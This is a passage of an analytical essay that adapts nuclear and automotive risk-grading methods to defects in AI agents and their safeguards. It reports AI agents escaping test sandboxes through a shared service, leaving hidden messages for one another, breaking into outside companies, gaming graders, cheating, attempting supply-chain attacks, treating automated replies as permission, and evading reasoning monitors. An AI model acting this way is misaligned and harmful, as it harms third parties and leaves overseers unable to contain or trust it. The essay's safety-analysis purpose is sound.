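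The security foundation OWASP has drafted an extension of CVSS for AI agents, called AIVSS. In version 0.5, from 2025, the analyst scores ten traits of the agent, such as its autonomy, memory and use of tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The analyst then averages the total with the CVSS score and multiplies the result by a factor for the current threat. If the flaw's CVSS score is 8.1 and the agent's traits total 6, the average is (8.1 + 6)/2 = 7.05, so counting the traits makes the flaw look less severe. And because the traits describe the agent rather than the flaw, two flaws in the same agent get the same trait total, even if a monitor covers only one of them.

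### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 comes closer to the nuclear method. Engineers pair a malfunction, such as a car braking by itself, with a driving situation, such as a busy motorway, and rate the combination on three scales.

- Severity runs from S1, light or moderate injuries, to S3, injuries that are probably fatal.
- Exposure runs from E1, a very rare situation, to E4, one that takes up more than a tenth of driving time.
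- Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 drivers in 100 could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 could.

The sum of the three numbers sets the level. A total of 10 is level D, the strictest, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Addition works for much the same reason as it did with the NRC's letters and credits, since each step on the exposure or controllability scale is roughly a factor of ten.

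"Exposure" in this standard means how often the driving situation arises, not how long a defect was in the car. Engineers assign the level before the safeguards exist and ignore the ones they plan to add, because the level determines how rigorous the design must be. They consider hidden faults and shared failures later. At level D, after excluding faults that are dangerous on their own, hidden faults may make up no more than a tenth of the remaining hardware failure rate. Engineers who divide a safety requirement between two parts must show that the parts are sufficiently independent.

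Controllability ratings assume that a person is the backup. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle a 737 MAX emergency, which would have meant a rating of C1. People can't correct an AI agent's action if they don't notice it, so the agent's rating would depend on whether anyone was watching.

### One rating for a whole model

In their risk reports, developers usually rate a model rather than a defect. In 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 as "very low" and the risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low". Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold. They also can't tell whether it rose because the model was more capable or because a safeguard was weaker, which would require different repairs.

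A rating of this kind also depends on how well the safeguards have been tested. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) sets out specific pathways to harm for another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. An analyst could not safely use the result as the whole system's probability of failure on demand, because the other components might fail more often than the tested one or pass nothing on to it.

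Evaluations also cannot reveal failures that they do not test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new evaluations and monitoring. A favourable rating issued before that trial would have been based on incomplete tests.

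OpenAI also judged a whole model in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to continue with tasks without asking permission. A yes-or-no judgement may be enough for a release decision, but it is less helpful to a developer with forty known defects in a model that is already in use.

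### Alerts and legal deadlines

OpenAI's newer rules for alerts apply to single failures. Monitors inspect a model's activity during training and testing and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff at any hour. According to Help Net Security, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

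Under the rule, as in the NRC's screening, doubt is a reason to go further. But the rule is meant to stop something that is happening now, so it doesn't need a frequency or an exposure time. OpenAI is still working out which behaviours belong at each severity level and how staff should respond.

The law mostly classifies defects by the harm they cause. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by consequences such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice gives providers two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. These deadlines amount to a rough severity scale, but it doesn't cover defects that have caused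 no harm. Under the code, providers should also supply data on near misses that seem connected with an incident.

Coverage is also a problem, because companies never release some of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU Act and a California law on frontier AI, applies to released models. It also covers internal use in some cases, but only for risks from a model getting around oversight.

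The table compares the schemes on the four quantities that decide a nuclear grade.

| Scheme | How often initiating events occur | Remaining safeguards | Exposure time | Dependence between safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | Only whether attackers already use the flaw | Optional adjustment | No | No |
| AIVSS, version 0.5 | Only a factor for the threat | Through CVSS | No | No |
| OpenAI's alert rule | No | No | No | No |
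| Anthropic's model ratings | Discussed in words | Discussed in words | Not calculated | Not calculated |
| EU incident reports | No | No | Dates reported, not weighed | No |
| ISO 26262 | Yes, for driving situations | The driver, at first | No, but limits hidden faults | Yes, in a separate analysis |

Of the six, only ISO 26262 requires a thorough analysis of dependence, and it does so at the design stage. None gives a figure for how much risk a defect added while the system was in use.

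### The break-in at Hugging Face

An accident revealed the best-documented AI defects of 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

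In August OpenAI published a technical report on what had gone wrong. One defect was in a shared service that the agents used to download software packages. Many agents used the same login and found that they could leave messages for one another there. The service also had flaws, unknown to OpenAI at the time, that let the agents reach the internet. The barrier between agents and the barrier around all of them, which looked like separate safeguards, therefore both depended on this one service.

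| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents store a file in the service, the first known case |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they let it continue |
| 4–6 July | The service breaks down; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and rebuild it |
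| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection, and it begins containment |

The exposure time was at least 91 days, from the first known file to the start of containment, minus the short period when the service was down. It was probably longer, because the weakness must have existed before an agent first used it.

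A second defect was in the model. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI reviewed the training records and found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by getting round the limits of a task. In one case an agent found a hidden reference program and copied it as its answer. Such probing became more common during one training run, and some training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Rebuilding the service in July did not address this defect. Within two days agents had found another flaw and a new way to leave messages, which fits Reason's warning about "tokenism". OpenAI stopped all use of the model on 25 July and shut down another version from the same family on 29 July.

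The initiating events were often tasks that the agents could not complete. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. OpenAI could have made trouble considerably less frequent by removing broken tasks, without improving any safeguards.

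METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) after two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, but the investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If so, hiding the answers better would not do much to fix the problem. The investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, so the account of those is OpenAI's own.

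### What was left to stop the agents

To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work for customers. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. The remaining safeguards were the sandbox, the network controls, a security monitoring tool and the people who answered its alerts.

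Some of these safeguards worked. The network controls refused one agent access to the internet on 9 July, but the agent then got around them through the shared service. The monitoring tool raised an alarm two weeks before the break-in, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the NRC's lowest-credit rule, the tool and the staff together would have received only as much credit as the staff's response deserved.

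OpenAI's later experiments suggest how much the missing safeguards might have reduced the risk. When the models ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product, their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. The NRC's screening tables would give a hundredfold reduction a credit of 2. But the experiments were preliminary, and a reduction measured for one agent may not hold for a large group. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and that one of them started the main message board, which over 50 others joined within a few hours. Even if each agent had been a hundred times less likely to misbehave, one of them might still have started the board, although fewer would have joined it.

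OpenAI also says its current monitor of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That seems plausible, but the company expanded the monitor after studying this incident. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had not seen.

OpenAI's report does not give the incident a severity grade. In it, OpenAI calls the circumstances a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" and acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed and failed to act on several of them. The closest thing to a grade at the time was the 27 June advice that the test could continue.

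A precursor analyst would have asked that day how likely serious harm was, given what had already failed. The agents had been reaching the internet for a month and had just taken administrative control of the service meant to contain them. Few technical barriers remained between them and other companies' systems. Even a crude estimate would have been high, and the analyst could have made it without knowing about Hugging Face.

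### Other escapes

The same kind of defect has appeared elsewhere. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, so the exposure may have lasted more than three months. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case on 9 September. It also reports that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate earlier in the year, and had turned a German website into a message board. A grade based only on the August report would have left out those incidents.

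METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. This would supply the records that a precursor programme needs. But neither METR's proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, nor OpenAI's plan of action includes the next step of calculating how close each incident came to something worse. Without that calculation, the incidents judged worst will tend to be those that did visible damage.

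### Reasoning that graders should not have seen

One group of defects was discovered without an accident. Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Developers try to keep this reasoning from the graders, the programs that assign rewards in training, because a model penalised for revealing misbehaviour in its reasoning may learn to stop mentioning it but continue doing it.

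Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally let graders read models' reasoning during training. OpenAI built a system to detect such errors, ran it on past training, and found them in part of the training of several recent models, including 1.5 per cent of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, one such error exposed about 8 per cent of reasoning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that it affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before anyone noticed. An earlier error had affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training.

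OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage. The graders had given similar scores with and without access to the reasoning, and a measure of how easily monitors could read the models had stayed fairly constant. In the NRC's terms, OpenAI had confirmed that the defect caused no loss of function, the finding that allows the NRC to stop assessing a reactor defect and grade it green.

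Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines how far that confirmation can be trusted. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said its evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the error had raised. He also described a case the evidence could not exclude. If a model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those, the penalty would apply to 1.5 in 100,000 of all episodes (the review prints a figure ten times higher, apparently a slip). The model might then learn to stop mentioning the wish without changing anything OpenAI measured.

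The difficulty is one of scale. Two graders that could not see the reasoning might disagree about 3 per cent of the time merely because their instructions differed slightly, so an effect of 1 per cent from seeing it could pass unnoticed. If the whole training run used ten trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process, the undetected pressure could have covered

0.01 × 0.015 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens.

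The reviewer thought this might be more than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such training makes reasoning unreliable. He estimated a roughly 3 per cent chance that the models had learned to suppress signs of dangerous aims. He also noted that the published evidence would not be at all convincing to a reader who assumed OpenAI might report selectively.

Grading this defect would be awkward even with better measurements. The review argues that a model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. If so, the monitor's probability of failure on demand has hardly changed, and the risk increase is small. Losing early evidence that a model has bad aims may matter more. A defect that conceals other defects lengthens their exposure time, and the NRC's formula has no term for that. The defect can also spread to new models, because developers sometimes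 train them on the output of old ones.

### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes a different way of judging whether training is safe enough to continue. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but OpenAI treats a full one as an aspiration, because new abilities emerge with each generation of models and make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

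The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures, many of which directly address the summer's defects. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training tasks and penalise models that exploit the test environment. Automatic graders should not see a model's reasoning. Teams should attack their own sandboxes and every service a model could reach, and keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. A live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically while it alerts a staff member.

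These rules apply only to reinforcement learning, not to models in use inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI had gone somewhat further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company's processes now include safety cases, and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and reach. The company relies on several layers of protection so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This works only to the extent that the layers fail on different occasions.

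Zvi doubted that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that full implementation would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it is now. The guidelines' value for grading would depend on how much of each safety case is numerical. A safety case is a judgement about a whole system at one time, and a defect discovered later makes one of its claims false. An analyst can then recalculate the risk by changing one figure if the case records how often each safeguard fails, but has to start from scratch if it records only that the safeguards are adequate. The guidelines call for monitors with high recall, meaning that they catch a large share of misbehaviour. A developer that measured recall on realistic cases would know how often the monitor fails on demand, which is one of the numbers needed for a grade.

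## Can the inputs be measured for an AI system?

Developers can measure some of the inputs, often faster than a reactor owner could. An AI agent in wide use may attempt thousands of risky actions a year, and a developer can run a monitor on thousands of test cases overnight. But the frequency of an initiating event changes with each new model and use, and tests predict how often a safeguard will fail on demand only if they resemble the situations in which it will be used.

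### Counting how often trouble starts

A developer's own usage records are the most direct source. If the developer logs every action an agent takes, it can count the attempted wrongful deletions and divide by the length of the period. This count misses any attempts that no person or monitor recognised, so staff also need to read a random sample of the actions that raised no alarm. Suppose an agent takes a million actions a year, and staff read 3,000 of them and find nothing wrong. By the arithmetic of testing explained below, up to 1 action in 1,000 could still be a wrongful attempt, or 1,000 a year.

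Incident reports can be used to calculate a rate only if they include the number of runs that went normally, and most don't. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, did include it when it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. AISI found that an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of those runs, or 8 per cent. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. The average also describes none of the models well, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

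Experts can estimate what nobody has counted, but they can be badly wrong about AI. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The people who made the prediction had designed the test, so their mistake did not come from unfamiliarity with it.

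Initiating events can be far more frequent for AI systems than for reactors, which makes their rate easier to measure. A plant loses outside power once in 10 to 100 years, so the NRC had to pool the records of many plants to get a rate. A developer that sees 100 wrongful attempts in a month knows the monthly rate to within about 20 per cent. But more frequent events also require much better safeguards. The top row of the NRC's screening table is for events that happen more than once in 10 years. If the table continued upwards in the same tenfold steps, an event that happened 1,000 times a year would be four rows higher, and the safeguards would need four more units of mitigation credit to get the same colour.

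People can also cause these events on purpose. A broken generator doesn't make a storm more likely to bring down a power line, but an attacker who hears of a gap in a permission rule will aim for it. The defect then raises both the frequency of the initiating event and the probability of failure on demand. Suppose outsiders try to mislead an agent 100 times a year and its monitor misses 1 attempt in 100, so one succeeds. A defect makes the monitor miss 1 in 10. If the number of attempts stayed the same, 10 would succeed each year, a risk increase of 9. If outsiders hear of the gap and make 1,000 attempts a year, 100 succeed, an increase of 99.

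The rate also depends on the model. AISI tested how often five models cheated in cybersecurity exercises, by taking shortcuts or doing things the rules prohibited. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. A developer that replaces one model with another can't assume the old rate still applies, even if the agent does the same job.

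### A thousand attempts at one safeguard

An agent that fails at something can try again within seconds. If a safeguard fails 1 time in 1,000 and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts gets past it is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 = 1 − 0.368 = 0.632,

or 63 per cent. After 3,000 attempts it is 95 per cent.

The grading formula accounts for repeated attempts within a task if the frequency counts each attempt, since 1,000 attempts, each with a 1/1,000 chance of failure, give one expected failure. An analyst who counts the whole task as one initiating event but still uses 1/1,000 as the probability of failure on demand will understate the probability of harm by a factor of more than 600.

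Real attempts are rarely independent. An agent that sends the same forbidden command to a fixed rule 1,000 times will get 1,000 refusals, but one that looks for another route after a refusal, as an agent did before the break-in at Hugging Face, may need far fewer attempts to succeed.

The response to a refusal therefore matters as much as the failure rate. If the safeguard stops the agent after catching it once, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding. If the safeguard allows ten attempts, the chance is about 1 in 100. A developer could reduce the limit from ten attempts to one without improving the monitor's accuracy.

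### What the Astra simulations measured

Simulations can help when the real event is too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested OpenAI's model for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. In each of 100 automatically written scenarios, the model had a hard cybersecurity challenge to solve, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be reachable by accident. Another AI model simulated the computers and websites, so no attack could reach a real target. The team ran each scenario five times, with OpenAI's classifiers meant to block such attacks switched off.

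GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These are conditional rates. They estimate how likely an attack is once the model is in a situation of this kind, and a grade needs a frequency:

attacks attempted per year = situations of this kind per year × probability of an attack in each.

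Suppose a company's agents carry out 50,000 tasks a year. If 1 task in 1,000 puts the model in such a situation, the company should expect 50 × 0.292 = 14.6 attempted attacks a year. If the share is 1 in 100,000, it should expect 0.146, which is two colour bands lower. The company could learn the actual share only from its own records, because the simulation doesn't measure it.

Switching off the classifiers was right for this purpose. A classifier is a safeguard, so its probability of failure on demand needs to be measured separately. With the classifiers on, the result would have mixed the two inputs. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but they did not measure how much.

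The simulation can also show what changes the rate. In the ten scenarios that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, Astra completed the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After the team added one line to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. A rate measured under the first instructions would be about six times too high for a company that used the second. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated that as approval. The rate would probably be different again if a person answered.

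Even the ranking of models depends on the situation, so an analyst who uses rates from one situation to rank models in another can get the order wrong. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports another simulation, of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra had 34 serious flags and Sol had 73. One of Astra's flags was for using a service's credentials to read Slack messages. Astra's rate was about 1 flag in 1,600 tasks, less than half of Sol's. In AISI's scenarios, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can hold because a model can behave better in most work and worse when it is stuck on a hard problem with open internet access.

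Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran the evaluation on eight models in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. Mythos 5 did worst, trying to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs. Astra tried in 32 per cent, and Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, in 0.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 never tried, although it had cheated in 11.4 per cent of AISI's other exercises. A developer therefore needs a separate frequency for each kind of misbehaviour, just as a reactor analyst has one for a loss of power and another for a broken pipe.

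Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. The same investigators rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer, this time with simulated tools, and added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person. With enough of these facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet with 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run. When the notes also told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

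### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Suppose a monitor catches every attack in *n* tests. If its true failure on demand is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high value of *p* would make the result very unlikely, so the result is evidence against it. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

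(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 tests without a failure, the developer can claim a probability of failure on demand of no more than about 1 in 100. The table gives the approximate number of tests needed for each of the NRC's mitigation credits, and how many tests a single failure adds.

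| Credit | Failure on demand | Tests needed if none fails | Tests needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

A monitor that only just deserves a credit of 4 would have a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. To have a 95 per cent chance, it could fail no more than about once in 585,000 tests, which is nearly 60 times less often than a credit of 4 requires.

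The 3/*n* limit is deliberately cautious, which suits screening, but a final grade should use a best estimate. If the analyst initially treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the best estimate after *n* tests without a failure is about 1/*n*, a third of the limit. That initial assumption is debatable, but it affects the estimate less as the number of tests grows.

According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), a program that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of doing so again, if nothing else is known about it. Aviation rules can demand less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any test programme could run, and Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the other kinds of evidence available could not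 fill the gap.

Grading a defect in an AI system seldom requires anything so extreme. Credits of 2 and 3 are achievable for a monitor that reads a record of actions and answers in seconds, but harder to achieve for a safeguard that can be tested only by letting an agent work against it for hours. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take more than 50 years back to back. If the developer changes the safeguard or the agent halfway through, the earlier tests strictly no longer count.

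### Tests that don't resemble use

The 3/*n* rule works only if the tests are a fair sample of the demands the monitor will face in use. Suppose 1 real attack in 100 is hidden in a very long record, and the monitor misses half of those. Its failure rate on demand is then at least 1 in 200. If none of the tests includes a long record, the monitor may pass 30,000 tests, and the rule will give a limit of 1 in 10,000, which is fifty times too low. More tests of the same kind would make the error worse, because the limit would keep falling while the real failure rate stayed the same.

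Tests that are nearly identical cause a similar problem. If a model made no attack in AISI's 500 runs, the rule would give a limit of 0.6 per cent. But those were five runs of each of 100 scenarios. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the developer would in effect have only 100 tests, and the limit would be 3 per cent. The right limit is probably between the two. Souly and colleagues also warn that they covered a limited number of scenarios and only one type of behaviour.

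A developer can reduce both problems by testing each kind of demand separately and weighting the results by how often each kind occurs. This needs fewer tests of the common cases and more of the rare, difficult ones. However, the developer still needs good records of real attempts to set the weights.

Models that recognise tests are harder to measure. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, the result is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, 30,000 clean tests count as at most 3,000, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results don't support any limit.

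There is evidence that test recognition already complicates these measurements. Mythos 5, which attacked in 60 per cent of runs, considered whether it was in an alignment test (a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent. The later Anthropic models attacked rarely or never and considered this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct rather than from recognising the test. An analyst who took the fall from 60 to 0.3 per cent at face value would enter an initiating event frequency 200 times lower for the new model. That estimate might be correct, or it might be too low.

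Recognising the test can also push the estimate up, because a model that believes the targets are fake may attack them when it would leave real ones alone. Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning fabricated results, but its reasons were sometimes poor. In one run it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters and treated the supposedly missing character as a sign of a simulation. Souly and colleagues think Astra may have been looking for a justification rather than acting on a real belief, in which case it might find a similar justification outside a test. The 29.2 per cent figure could therefore be too high or too low for real use, and nobody yet knows which.

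A monitor's failure on demand has the same weakness if the test attacks are unlike those a capable model would make. OpenAI found that Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed them to do so. A monitor may therefore fail much more often against a model that is trying to hide its misbehaviour than against one that is careless. Mythos 5 posed a different problem in an incident that Anthropic disclosed. The model had wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable, and Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged reasoning that looked innocent. Tests in which the model openly states a bad intention would not reveal this kind of failure.

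The safeguard's rating can also fall sharply when the model changes. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every attempt. The network's defences were the same, but their probability of failure on demand went from near 0 to near 1. These figures describe only the simulation, which Help Net Security says was easier than a well-defended company in several ways: no security staff were watching, one of Windows' protections was off, and a badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Engadget reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

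### Two attempts to put numbers on AI risk

Researchers have begun to adapt nuclear methods despite these problems. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called PRA for AI, with a workbook that developers, evaluators and regulators can fill in. The framework is meant for the risks that a whole system poses to society rather than for single defects.

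An assessor begins by listing the system's capabilities, specialist knowledge and affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do), and the areas of life it could affect. The list is meant to uncover hazards that people would miss if they started from well-known dangers. The assessor then traces pathways from each item to possible harms, and also works backwards from each harm to its possible causes. For the agent with the new storage tool, the forward search might start from "can delete files" and arrive at a customer's lost records. Working backwards from those lost records might then reveal a second cause, such as an account that can erase the backups.

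Next, the assessor splits each pathway into parts that are easier to judge and places the pathway's likelihood and severity in bands, using reference examples as a guide. The assessor also writes down the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The workbook combines the results into a report card of overall risk levels. Throughout, the assessor is supposed to use suspected pathways to decide what to test, and may revise a pathway's estimate based on the test results.

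Each band may be a factor of ten wide. Wisakanto and colleagues avoid exact probabilities because they doubt that anyone can derive them for AI. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and combine those rates, as an engineer can with a power grid's generators, lines and breakers. An AI system may also start to fail in new ways while it is in use.

Bands a factor of ten wide suit the NRC's colours, which are equally wide, but they are too coarse for calculating a risk increase by subtraction. If an assessor puts the harm at between 1 and 10 incidents a year both with and without a defect, the increase could be anything from zero to nine. It would be better to estimate how much the defect changes the probability that one safeguard fails when needed, and to use the bands only for inputs the defect doesn't affect.

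SaferAI, a research organisation, has estimated the damage from AI-assisted cybercrime. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the method. Analysts choose representative scenarios by attacker, target and means of attack, and use historical data to estimate the damage without AI. They then ask experts how much a model's score on a hacking test should change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the harm done. Each answer becomes a range of probabilities rather than a single number. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to calculate the spread of annual damage. SaferAI has also tried replacing some of the experts with language models.

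The difference between the damage with AI and without it is a risk increase in the NRC's sense, with the model in place of the defect. A developer could use the method to grade a broken filter by comparing the damage when criminals can use the model freely with the damage when the filter works. But the developer would need to know the probability that the filter fails on demand, which can't be worked out from a hacking test score.

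Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts to list the remaining obstacles, some of which concern data. A benchmark shows whether a model has an ability but not how often people will use it to do harm. Incident databases over-represent the cases that people chose to report, and often omit what the AI contributed. As criminals adopt AI for ordinary work, it also becomes harder to establish a baseline for how much damage they would do without it, and researchers may have to run experiments with volunteers instead.

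Researchers also disagree about how to structure the models. Some AI risks might suit event trees, while others might suit networks of linked probabilities or something else, so two teams studying the same risk may produce results that cannot be compared. Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Checking this assumption soon becomes laborious because the number of possible pairwise links rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. The workshop's list of problems also includes how to validate a model, how to track its assumptions and who should maintain it.

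### Rough numbers or none

People who accept these difficulties still disagree about whether to estimate risk numerically. Jackson and colleagues argue for numbers because verbal standards are vague. Companies' safety rules use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon, and two careful readers could apply the phrase differently. Without numbers, it is also hard to compare risks or tell whether a safeguard is worth its cost. They add that building a risk model is useful even before anyone fills in the figures, because it shows which step in a chain of events matters most and where evidence is missing.

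The objection is that a calculated figure looks more reliable than its inputs. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of five inputs, and each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is likely to be within a factor of about 12 of the truth. If they all have the same cause, such as an analyst who underestimates what new models can do, the product could be wrong by a factor of 243. An analyst who assumes the errors are independent will report the smaller range. An error of a factor of 12 could move a defect by one colour, and an error of a factor of 243 could move it by two or three.

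The FAA's estimate for the 737 MAX explicitly assumed that 99 crews in 100 would cope, so critics could later find that assumption and question it. But the FAA had the estimate before the second crash, and it did not prevent the crash. If the FAA had relied on an unstated belief that pilots would manage, it would have made the same decision and left less to learn from.

Rough numbers seem easier to justify for ranking defects than for declaring a system safe. An error that affects every defect's estimate equally doesn't change their order. But a claim that the total risk is acceptably low depends on the absolute figure, including the risk from pathways nobody thought of. In either case, the analyst should report the range with the estimate. If a defect's range runs from white to red, that is a reason to measure the input that causes the spread before arguing about the colour.

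### Grading without a calculation

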